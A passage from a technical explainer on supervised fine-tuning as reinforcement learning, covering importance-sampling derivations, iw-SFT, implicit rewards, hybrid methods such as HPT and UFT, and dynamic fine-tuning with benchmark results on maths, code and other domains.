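The derivation uses importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution using samples from another. Each sample is weighted by its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. Here the first is the distribution of demonstrations and the second is the model's own distribution.

Take a prompt $x$ with the demonstrated answer $y^*$. SFT moves the model in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$.

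1. Write this as a sum over every possible answer, with an indicator that is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for anything else:

$$\sum_y \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

2. Multiply and divide each term by the model's probability of that answer:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

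3. A sum weighted by $\pi_\theta$ is an average over answers sampled from the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

The supervised fine-tuning gradient is the policy gradient for a reward of 1 when the model reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, except that it has an extra factor of $1/\pi_\theta$.

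In the three-token example, the model gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the demonstration continues with C. The model samples C once in 100 tries, and the extra factor is then $1/0.01 = 100$. The two cancel on average. These are the resulting pushes on the logits, where a positive number raises the logit:

| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, reward 1 for C | −0.009 | −0.0009 | +0.0099 |
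| The same with the factor of 100 | −0.90 | −0.09 | +0.99 |

The second row is the ordinary SFT update. If the demonstration had continued with A, the factor would have been 1.1, so SFT and the plain policy gradient would have given nearly the same update.

The factor becomes enormous for whole answers. A model that gives each of 200 demonstrated tokens a probability of 0.9 would generate the full demonstration about once in 1.4 billion tries, which is too rare to estimate this policy gradient by sampling. *GFT* describes SFT as a degenerate case of reinforcement learning, with a very sparse reward and high variance. That variance applies to the sampled version, though, because SFT is given the rewarded answer and computes its contribution directly.

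Wu and colleagues attribute much of SFT's poor generalisation to the factor $1/\pi_\theta$, which makes the implicit reward largest for the demonstrations that are least likely under the model. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels this factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability.

### SFT as a lower bound on expected reward

In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) base the reward on how people select the training data. People usually curate demonstrations, keeping the good answers and discarding the rest, so we can assign a reward of 1 to every answer that would pass the filter and 0 to every other answer. They show that SFT then maximises a lower bound on the expected reward.

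*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) spells out the proof. Let $\pi_D$ be the source of the answers before filtering and $R$ the reward. Importance sampling turns the expected reward into an average over that source, and the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$ does the rest:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[ \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_D(y)} R(y) \right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[ R(y) \left( 1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_D(y)} \right) \right]$$

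Only $\log \pi_\theta$ on the right-hand side depends on the model being trained, so maximising that side amounts to SFT on the answers with reward 1. The equality on the left assumes that the model generates only answers the source could also produce. Real models violate this assumption, but the bound still holds because leaving out some correct answers can only lower the total.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the source always writes C and only C earns a reward. When the model gives C a probability of 0.01, its expected reward is 0.01, but the bound is $1 + \log 0.01 = -3.6$, which is uninformative because the reward cannot be negative. The bound rises above zero only when C's probability passes 0.37, and at 0.90 it is 0.895, almost exact. At 0.01, the bound's slope is 100 times that of the true expected reward, the same factor that Wu and colleagues found.

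Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) tightens the bound by multiplying the SFT term by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iw-SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D} \left[ \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_D(y)} \log \pi_\theta(y) \right]$$

If we hold the exact ratio fixed during each step, the gradient is that of the expected reward on the demonstrated answers. In the example, the ratio is 0.01, which cancels the factor of 100. In practice, the source's probabilities are often unknown, so iw-SFT computes the ratio with a separate reference model. It also keeps the ratio between a lower and an upper limit. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses iw-SFT as a baseline with the original limits of 0.2 and 1.8. With those limits, C would get a fifth of its normal SFT step rather than a hundredth.

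Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. Wu and colleagues also tested iw-SFT, training for a single epoch, and averaged accuracy over five maths benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | SFT | iw-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 30.3 |
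| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 39.6 |

The gains are large for the three models already specialised in maths and small or negative for the two Llama models. All five benchmarks test the skill being trained, so they don't measure forgetting. A tighter bound also doesn't guarantee stable training. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* shows that DFT, too, has a tighter bound than SFT, but finds DFT unstable on some tasks.

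### An implicit reward without a KL term

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, connect SFT to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the formula from the first section in which the best policy under a KL penalty is the starting model $\pi_0$ reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Solving it for the reward gives, up to terms that Wang and colleagues treat as constants,

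$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Any fine-tuned model therefore has an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely each answer has become. In the example, one SFT step of size 1 raises C's probability from 0.01 to about 0.057, so C's implicit reward is $1.7\beta$. B also becomes more likely, so its implicit reward is positive even though no demonstration contained it, whereas its reward under the first identity is zero.

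Wang and colleagues begin with an objective that matches the expert's behaviour while a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Substituting the implicit reward gives the SFT loss plus terms that don't depend on the current model. These terms include the starting model's log-probability, which therefore adds nothing to the gradient, so nothing in SFT keeps the model near its starting point. The derivation measures the mismatch with the expert by total variation and uses a simplification that is valid only for rewards in a bounded range. The implicit reward is a log ratio, which can fall outside that range, so the derivation is better evidence that SFT resembles DPO than that the two are exactly equivalent.

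Their remedy is a lower learning rate. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on chat data and then applied DPO, the lower rate during SFT raised one instruction-following win rate from 15.6% to 21.5%. They also derived losses that keep the KL term, and these improved win rates after DPO by up to 4 points. These results concern chat quality after a second stage of training. The missing KL term is a doubtful explanation for forgetting, since Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and in most cases retention stayed about the same.

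*Beyond Imitation* (2025) recovers a reward for every token by taking the finished SFT model's log-probability of that token. This reward differs from the one underlying the demonstrations by an amount that depends only on the prefix, so both give the same policy gradient.

| Account | Implicit reward | Relation to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 1 for an exact match, times $1/\pi_\theta$ | same gradient |
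| Qin and Springenberg | 1 for any answer that passes curation | SFT maximises a lower bound |
| Wang and colleagues | log ratio of the trained to the starting model | the model is optimal for this reward |
| *Beyond Imitation* | log-probability of each token after SFT | a reward recovered from the trained model |

Even the first of these rewards is not unique. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that subtracting the same baseline from every token's reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. With a baseline of 1, C's reward in the example becomes 99 and A and B each get −1. The average update is the same, but SFT now appears to punish wrong answers.

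### One formula with four components

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, collect the gradients of many training methods into a single expression, the unified policy gradient estimator:

$$\mathbf{1}_{\text{stable}}\; \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\; \hat{A}\; \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$$

The last component, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$, is the direction that makes the text more likely. The advantage $\hat{A}$ measures how good the text is. The denominator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a probability that sets the size of the step, and the mask $\mathbf{1}_{\text{stable}}$ switches off updates that might destabilise training. Methods differ in how they fill in the first three:

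| Method | Denominator | Advantage | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | current model | 1 | none |
| REINFORCE | current model | +1 or −1 | none |
| GRPO | model that wrote the rollouts | score relative to the group | clipping |
| SRFT, on its demonstrations | 1 | score relative to the group | none |

(SRFT trains on demonstrations and rollouts together.) The first two rows agree whenever REINFORCE gets a correct answer. They then differ only in who wrote the text, and the formula has no component for that. Lv and colleagues treat the choice of data as a step before the formula, but that choice mattered most in the experiments on forgetting.

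They also derive the formula from a common objective, the expected reward minus $\mu$ times the forward KL from the demonstrations to the model. Its gradient is the policy gradient plus $\mu$ times the SFT gradient. They conclude that the two can be trained together without intrinsic conflict, but two terms in one objective can still push a logit in opposite directions. If B and C are both correct and the demonstration uses C, the policy gradient raises B's logit by 0.081 while SFT lowers it by 0.09.

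### Switching between demonstrations and rollouts

Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), which Lv and colleagues built on this formula, decides separately for each question whether to use SFT or reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers the question eight times, and a program checks the answers.
2. If the share of correct answers is at or below a threshold, the model trains on the demonstration with SFT.
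3. Otherwise, it trains on its own eight answers with a version of GRPO.

The threshold is 0 for Qwen models, so they are trained on a demonstration only when all eight attempts fail. For Llama it is 2/8, so training switches to reinforcement learning when at least three attempts are correct. This rule does not follow from the formula, but it makes sense because when all eight attempts fail, they get the same score and GRPO provides no learning signal.

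If C is the only correct token in the example, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, so HPT nearly always uses the demonstration. Once C's probability reaches 0.30, all eight fail only 6% of the time. HPT therefore uses the demonstration for each question less often as the model learns to answer it.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths and also tested it on two sets of science questions, ARC-c and GPQA-Diamond. LUFFY, one of their baselines, adds demonstrations to reinforcement learning throughout training.

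| Method | Average of six maths tests | ARC-c | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.3 | 30.9 | 28.3 |
| SFT | 44.5 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| GRPO | 43.1 | 81.2 | 36.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5 | 67.7 | 30.8 |
| LUFFY | 49.8 | 80.8 | 39.4 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 81.6 | 42.9 |

HPT did best in every column. On maths, it also scored 41.9 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 36.9 for SFT and 34.0 for GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 18.2, compared with 5.9 for SFT and 9.6 for GRPO.

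The science scores are a poor test of retention, however. Both tests are multiple choice, usually with four options, and the model started only slightly above the 25% it would get by guessing, so it had little measured ability to lose. Lv and colleagues also suggest that HPT reduces the risk of forgetting, because of the 500 problems in MATH-500, the HPT model solved 58 that the GRPO model missed and missed only 15 that the GRPO model solved. But this compares two trained models on the kind of task they trained for, so it does not measure forgetting.

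Given up to 1,024 attempts per problem, models whose training included SFT solved more problems than the GRPO model, and HPT solved the most. Lv and colleagues suggest that outside demonstrations supply knowledge the model's own rollouts lack. However, HPT needs both demonstrations and an answer checker, and it generates eight answers even for questions where it then uses SFT.

### Partial demonstrations as hints

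Unified Fine-Tuning (UFT; Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) combines demonstrated text and the model's own text in a single answer. The model receives the problem and the first part of a demonstrated solution, called the hint, and writes the rest itself. In the three-token example, a hint that includes C lets the model practise continuing from C, which it would otherwise reach once in a hundred tries.

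Training has to phase out hints because the model won't have them when it is used. UFT starts by revealing a share $p$ of the solution and lowers $p$ to zero along a cosine curve. For a solution of $L$ sentences, it draws the hint's length from a binomial distribution with mean $pL$. With ten sentences and $p = 0.3$, the hint averages three sentences but varies from one attempt to the next. This variation avoids the sudden changes that occur when trainers shorten all hints at once. In the experiment that compared these schedules, hints ended at step 300.

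The objective has a part for each kind of text. On the model's own continuation, UFT maximises the reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving a reference model. On a hint of length $l$, it adds the usual SFT term:

$$\beta \sum_{h=0}^{l-1} \log \pi_\theta(a_h^* \mid s_h^*)$$

Here $a_h^*$ is the next piece of the demonstration and $s_h^*$ is everything before it. UFT is ordinary reinforcement learning when $p = 0$ throughout, and SFT when $p = 1$.

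Liu and colleagues tested UFT on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion, using Countdown, maths problems and logic puzzles. UFT generally outperformed both SFT and reinforcement learning. In an ablation, reinforcement learning with UFT's hint schedule but no SFT term did worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning and, on the smallest Llama, worse than SFT alone. With the SFT term added, small models matched the two-stage method. So hints helped the model find rewards, but it still needed to imitate the demonstrations to learn what it didn't know.

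They also prove that hints can greatly reduce the number of solutions a model must try. Suppose a solution takes $H$ steps with $B$ options at each. For any reinforcement learning algorithm, there is a problem of this kind on which it must try at least $B^H/4$ complete solutions to reach a 50% success rate. The number UFT needs grows only as $B H^5 \log B$. With ten options and ten steps, the reinforcement learning minimum is 2.5 billion, while UFT needs about 2.3 million times an unknown constant. This is a worst case, and a pretrained model that already favours sensible steps has far less to search.

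### What the identity proves

HPT and UFT change which text the model trains on, whereas the importance-weight identity only rewrites an existing gradient. The same three steps would work for pretraining or any other training that maximises log-probability. Wu and colleagues say that the reinforcement learning description "serves solely as a theoretical lens". Jiang and colleagues go further, writing that combining the SFT and reinforcement learning objectives "ultimately collapses to the RL objective". That is true of the notation, but the model still trains on text it did not generate.

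The difference matters most for prefixes. We can apply the identity one token at a time, in theory sampling each next token from the model, but as Li and colleagues point out, the text before it still comes from the demonstration. Reinterpreting the loss therefore gives the model no more practice at recovering from mistakes partway through its own solutions. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) avoids this confusion by describing each method with three separate choices: where the prefixes come from, where the next tokens come from, and how much each token counts. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) also classifies methods first by who generated the text.

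The identity does show that SFT takes much larger steps on unlikely tokens than a policy gradient that rewards the same token. But the factor $1/\pi_\theta$ overstates their absolute size. As Li and colleagues note, the sampling probability cancels this factor, so the push on a logit stays bounded. The usual form of the SFT gradient already shows this bound. If C's probability fell from 0.01 to one in a million, the factor would grow from 100 to a million, while the push on C's logit would grow only from 0.99 to 0.999999.

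Dividing by a small probability is not always a mistake. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) conversely writes reinforcement learning as SFT on the model's own successful answers. Its method, MaxRL, divides each reward by the model's overall chance of success on the prompt. If B and C are both correct, that chance is 0.10, so both get a factor of 10, whereas SFT on a demonstration of C gives C a factor of 100 and B nothing. If only C is correct, MaxRL's ideal gradient is exactly the SFT gradient. The important difference is that MaxRL also counts other correct answers, which a single demonstration cannot supply.

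The equivalence is stronger when the training data come from the current model. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that SFT on the model's own valid answers gives the REINFORCE gradient for a binary reward, apart from a scale factor equal to the share of valid answers. Importance weights are needed only if some of the answers come from another source.

None of this establishes that SFT with smaller steps on unlikely tokens would retain as much as on-policy training, and the evidence from the earlier experiments is mixed. In ParityMNIST, the starting model already assigned fairly high probability to the oracle labels, so their factors were small, and SFT on them caused the least forgetting. But Self-SFT also used answers the model had written itself, and it sometimes caused more forgetting than SFT on a larger model's answers.

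## Weighting each token by the model's own probability

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token, so it takes smaller steps on unlikely tokens. Wu and colleagues implement it by changing one line of SFT code. It needs no reward, second model or rollouts, so it takes about as much compute as SFT.

### The loss and its stop-gradient

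For a prompt $x$ with the demonstrated answer $y^*$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)\, \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The symbol $\text{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient, an operation that treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. The weight still changes from one step to the next because it depends on the current model's probability for the token.

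The method would not work without the stop-gradient. Each term would then be $-p \log p$, which is zero at both $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ and peaks at about $p = 0.37$. Gradient descent would therefore make any demonstrated token with a probability below 0.37 even less likely. In the three-token example, where C has a probability of 0.01, every demonstration of C would push that probability down. With the stop-gradient, DFT always pushes the demonstrated token's logit up.

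The software still displays $-p \log p$ as the loss, though, so it can rise while the model improves. If C's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.37, its displayed loss rises from 0.05 to 0.37.

### One weight per token

The importance-sampling argument for DFT concerns whole answers, which suggests weighting each answer by its total probability. These totals are tiny, about one in 1.4 billion for the 200-token answer from the previous section, which has a probability of 0.9 per token. A single token with probability 0.01 would also cut the weight of every other token in the answer a hundredfold.

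Wu and colleagues compared several weights on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in maths, and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Weight on the loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 15.92 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 15.75 |
| Geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities | 17.21 |
| None (ordinary SFT) | 18.01 |
| Each token's own probability (DFT) | 31.58 |

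The geometric mean doesn't vanish for long answers (it is 0.9 for the 200-token one), but it gives every token in an answer the same weight, and it did no better than SFT. DFT's advantage therefore seems to come from giving tokens within an answer different weights. These results fit the theory poorly, because the model learned nothing when trained with the weight that follows directly from the argument about whole answers. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) repeats the derivation one token at a time, so that the factors $1/p$ and $p$ cancel exactly.

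The per-token weight is older than DFT. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, used it in GOLD, a method they tested on summarisation, translation and question writing. They found that multiplying the weights along an answer made training slower and more sensitive to its settings. They note that the per-token version is biased because it combines the demonstrator's prefixes with the model's preferences over the next token.

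In GOLD's simplest variant, every demonstration gets a reward of 1, and the gradient is essentially the same as DFT's. However, GOLD starts from a model that has already had ordinary supervised training, and it can set a minimum weight. With a minimum of 0.1, C's weight would be ten times its weight in DFT.

### Maximising a probability instead of its logarithm

DFT's gradient simplifies through the same identity as the policy gradient:

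$$p \, \nabla \log p = \nabla p$$

DFT therefore raises the sum of the demonstrated tokens' probabilities, while SFT raises the sum of their logarithms. The first sum is the number of tokens the model would get right, on average, if it sampled each one given the demonstrated text before it. The second is the log-probability of the whole answer. A single token with probability near zero can lower SFT's sum without limit, but it can lower DFT's by at most 1, so neglecting a few tokens does little to reduce DFT's sum.

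Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, derive the push on the demonstrated token's logit for any loss that depends only on its probability. It is $1-p$ for SFT and $p(1-p)$ for DFT:

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push from SFT | Push from DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

The two methods have similar effects on tokens the model already expects. DFT's update is largest for tokens with a probability of 0.5, where the model is uncertain, and it is about as small for a token at 0.01 as for one the model already predicts confidently.

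In the three-token example with C demonstrated, DFT divides the whole SFT update by 100, which leaves the plain policy gradient with a reward of 1 for C. One step of size 1 raises C's probability from 0.01 to 0.0102, compared with 0.057 under SFT. If the demonstration continues with A instead, DFT raises A's logit by 0.09, nearly as much as SFT's 0.10.

This makes little difference if C is only the first word of another phrasing, but if C is a new fact, the model barely learns it from DFT. This is the method's main weakness. In maths solutions, the neglected tokens seem to mostly affect wording. Among the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT, Wu and colleagues generally found connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas.

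### The opposite choice in focal loss

Focal loss, a well-known method from computer vision, weights examples the other way round. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for networks that find objects in pictures. Such a network may check 100,000 locations in an image, only a few of which contain an object. Each empty location adds little to the loss, but together they can swamp the rest. Focal loss shrinks the contribution of examples the network already gets right:

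$$-(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

With $\gamma = 2$, which worked best in the experiments, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 1% of its usual loss and one with $p = 0.01$ keeps 98%. DFT would keep 1% of the loss at $p = 0.01$.

The two choices suit different data. A location in a picture either contains a car or doesn't, so a model can usually learn something from a hard example. An unlikely token in a written solution may be one of several good ways to continue. DFT resembles robust losses, which give less weight to badly fitted examples in case they are errors in the data. Lin and colleagues contrast these losses with focal loss. Wu and colleagues explain DFT's reversal of focal loss differently, arguing that models used to learn too little from their data and now tend to memorise it.

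Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, compared the two weights on 20,000 maths problems with otherwise identical settings. Focal loss did worse than SFT on all six models they trained. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 14.6 before training, 3.3 after training with focal loss, 15.5 with SFT and 29.3 with DFT.

### Results in mathematics and code

For their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained five base models on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of maths problems with step-by-step solutions. SFT and DFT used the same learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for four of the models and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for Llama-3.1-8B. Each trained model then answered the five benchmarks 16 times, sampling at temperature 1.0, which leaves its token probabilities unchanged. These are the gains in average accuracy over the untrained models, in percentage points:

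| Model | Gain from SFT | Gain from DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.05 | 3.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.33 | 10.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 7.18 | 15.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.09 | 15.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.37 | 15.90 |

DFT also beat iw-SFT, Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted method, on every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The average for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hides some losses from SFT, which helped on the two easier-to-improve benchmarks and did harm on the three sets of competition problems:

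| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 31.66 | 43.76 | 64.89 |
| Minerva Math | 8.51 | 13.04 | 20.94 |
| Olympiad Bench | 15.88 | 12.63 | 27.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 4.16 | 1.87 | 6.87 |
| AMC 2023 | 19.38 | 18.75 | 38.13 |

Wu and colleagues compared SFT and DFT on this model at four learning rates, from $10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and DFT scored higher at each. Both methods did best at the middle rates, so lowering the rate within this range does not close the gap. The runs measured only maths accuracy and don't show which rate best preserves other abilities.

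Li, Qiu and colleagues confirmed the maths result by maximising token probability directly on NuminaMath data. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.0 to 32.8, while SFT reached 17.0. They also tried ordinary SFT that skips every token with a probability below 0.2. This scored 32.0 on the same model and 38.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where maximising probability scored 36.5. Most of the benefit here therefore comes from leaving out the unlikely tokens, and the exact form of the weight matters little.

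Better demonstrations help SFT too. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for three epochs on about 45,000 problems with checked DeepSeek-R1 solutions. The model scored 29.2 with SFT and 38.2 with DFT.

For code, they trained three Qwen models on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, using the highest-rated answer to each. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 62.2 to 54.9 after SFT and rose to 67.7 after DFT. Its average over eight programming languages was 57.8 before training, 57.6 after SFT and 62.3 after DFT. The two 3-billion-parameter models gained between 1.8 and 4.8 points from DFT on these measures. On maths problems with pictures, DFT beat SFT by less than 2 points on each of three benchmarks.

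### Training on the model's own correct answers

Wu and colleagues also tried DFT as offline reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 100,000 maths questions four times each, and a program kept the roughly 140,000 correct answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is ordinary SFT on such answers, much like the Self-SFT of Chen and colleagues. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms in which the model generates new answers throughout training.

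| Method | Who writes the training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | the untrained model | 23.20 |
| RFT | the untrained model | 23.97 |
| PPO | the current model | 28.66 |
| GRPO | the current model | 32.00 |
| DFT | the untrained model | 35.43 |

RFT and DFT used the same answers and training settings, so the weight alone accounts for the 11.5-point difference between them. DFT's lead over GRPO is harder to interpret because GRPO ran at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a fiftieth of DFT's, and the experiment covered only one small model and one kind of task.

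### How much of the gain is sharpening

Maximising a probability also pushes the model towards the most common continuation. Suppose the demonstrations continue a certain prefix with B 60% of the time and with C 40% of the time. SFT trains the model to match these shares, so a token sampled from the model matches the demonstrated one 52% of the time. DFT instead maximises this match rate, which reaches 60% when the model always writes B and never C.

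Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, prove a general version. If each round of DFT reaches its optimum, the new model's probabilities are proportional to the old ones times the shares in the data:

$$p_{k+1}(v) \propto p_{\text{data}}(v)\, p_k(v)$$

Repeating this indefinitely puts all the probability on the most common token in the data, provided the model initially gave it some probability. Real training stops long before that, but Hu and colleagues found that DFT quickly concentrated nearly all the probability on the model's top token.

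The formula also applies to the offline experiment, where the model generated the data itself. If we ignore the filter for correctness, one ideal round squares the model's probabilities and rescales them, exactly as sampling at temperature 0.5 does. In the three-token example, this would raise A's probability from 0.90 to 0.99.

Sharpening can raise scores without teaching the model any mathematics, because sampling at temperature 1.0 occasionally draws an unlikely token that derails a long solution. In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) added a penalty for spread-out token probabilities to ordinary SFT, which improved accuracy in both maths and code. In Pang and He's older experiments, GOLD's advantage also depended on how they generated text. One variant beat ordinary training at question writing by 1.9 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference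 text, when the model always chose its most likely token, and by 5.3 points when it sampled from its 20 most likely tokens.

Hu and colleagues evaluated DFT at temperature 0.7, also leaving out the least likely tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 10,000 NuminaMath examples at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and used the same five benchmarks:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
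|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.72 | 61.08 |
| SFT | 33.86 | 57.54 |
| DFT | 35.93 | 49.81 |

DFT gained 2.2 points here, compared with 15.9 in the original experiment. The scores after DFT are similar (35.9 and 37.2), but the untrained model scored 33.7 here and 21.3 in the original experiment, which sampled at temperature 1.0. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the amount of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature. It does suggest that sampling more conservatively from the untrained model could have produced much of the original gain. The last column shows that the DFT model solved fewer problems in eight attempts than the untrained model.

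The speed of the original gains also suggests that DFT brings out what the model could already do. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT passed SFT's best accuracy within 10 to 20 steps, after at most about 5,000 examples, which would be very fast for learning new mathematics.

### Retention and the demonstrator's text

These experiments measure generalisation in mathematics and code, not whether a model keeps unrelated abilities. The code experiment comes closest to testing that, because UltraFeedback is a general collection of prompts rather than a programming dataset. SFT on it lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval score by 7.3 points, and DFT avoided that loss. But this is a single benchmark, and Wu and colleagues used it to measure gains.

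DFT also doesn't reliably keep the model close to its starting point. Hu and colleagues tracked the KL divergence from the initial model during training and found that DFT moved much farther than SFT. Smaller steps on unlikely tokens can still add up to a large change if they all sharpen the distribution. The size of the measured change depends on the direction of the KL. In the three-token example, a model that always writes A has a KL divergence of only 0.11 from the starting model when we average over its own choices, but an infinite one when we average over the starting model's. The larger KL is evidence against the idea that DFT protects old abilities by staying near the starting model, but it doesn't prove that DFT forgets more.

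Like SFT, DFT also trains on the demonstrator's text, so it gives the model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

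## When unlikely tokens carry the lesson

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) takes small steps on every token the model gives a low probability. Suppose a model gives the next token of a demonstration a probability of 0.01. The token may be a mistake, such as a wrong digit in a worked solution. It may be a harmless difference of style, such as an opening "Let" where the model would write "Suppose". Or it may carry the fact the demonstration is meant to teach, such as "Greece" in a statement that the city of Bergadena is in Greece. (Researchers invented Bergadena for an experiment discussed below, so no model could have known this.) Ideally the model would ignore the mistake and learn the fact, but DFT can't separate them by probability because it is the same in each case.

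Li, Qiu and colleagues show how strongly results depend on why a token is unlikely. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on OpenBookQA, multiple-choice questions on facts and common sense, using either SFT or a loss that maximises each token's probability, which has the same gradient as DFT. With the original labels, SFT did slightly better, at 95.0% against 93.4%. When they corrupted some of the labels, SFT fell to 27.0%, close to guessing, while the probability loss still reached 91.6%. SFT's large drop is surprising because they describe the corruption as small.

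### The model-capability continuum

Across 8 models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains, Li, Qiu and colleagues found that the better loss depends on how capable the model already is in the domain. They call this the model-capability continuum. They place a task on it by averaging the probabilities that the model assigns to the training data's tokens before fine-tuning. The average is about 0.8 for maths solutions, 0.50 to 0.59 for medical reasoning, and 0.01 to 0.07 for puzzles that require reading words drawn in ASCII art.

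| Domain and model | Before training | SFT | Probability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63.6 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Seven languages with little training text, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| ASCII-art puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

On the puzzles, the probability loss did worse than teach nothing. A more lenient score, which measures how closely the answer's spelling resembles the right one, rose from 44.9 to 82.5 with SFT and fell to 10.2 with the probability loss. (Three other models solved almost no puzzles with either loss.)

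Both losses belong to one family, with a setting $\alpha$ that controls how strongly the loss discounts unlikely tokens:

$$\frac{1-p^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

The gradient on the demonstrated token's logit has magnitude $p^{\alpha}(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the SFT gradient, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the gradient of the probability loss. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a token with probability 0.01 still gets nearly two thirds of its SFT gradient. In maths, accuracy rose until $\alpha$ reached about 1 and then levelled off. On the puzzles, the best value was 0.1, the smallest tested, and accuracy dropped quickly as $\alpha$ approached 1.

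They also looked for the same reversal within a single domain, general instruction following. The model trained with the probability loss won 41% of head-to-head comparisons with its SFT counterpart at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion. They attribute the trend to model size alone, but the learning rate also fell from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the smallest model to $10^{-6}$ for the largest, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

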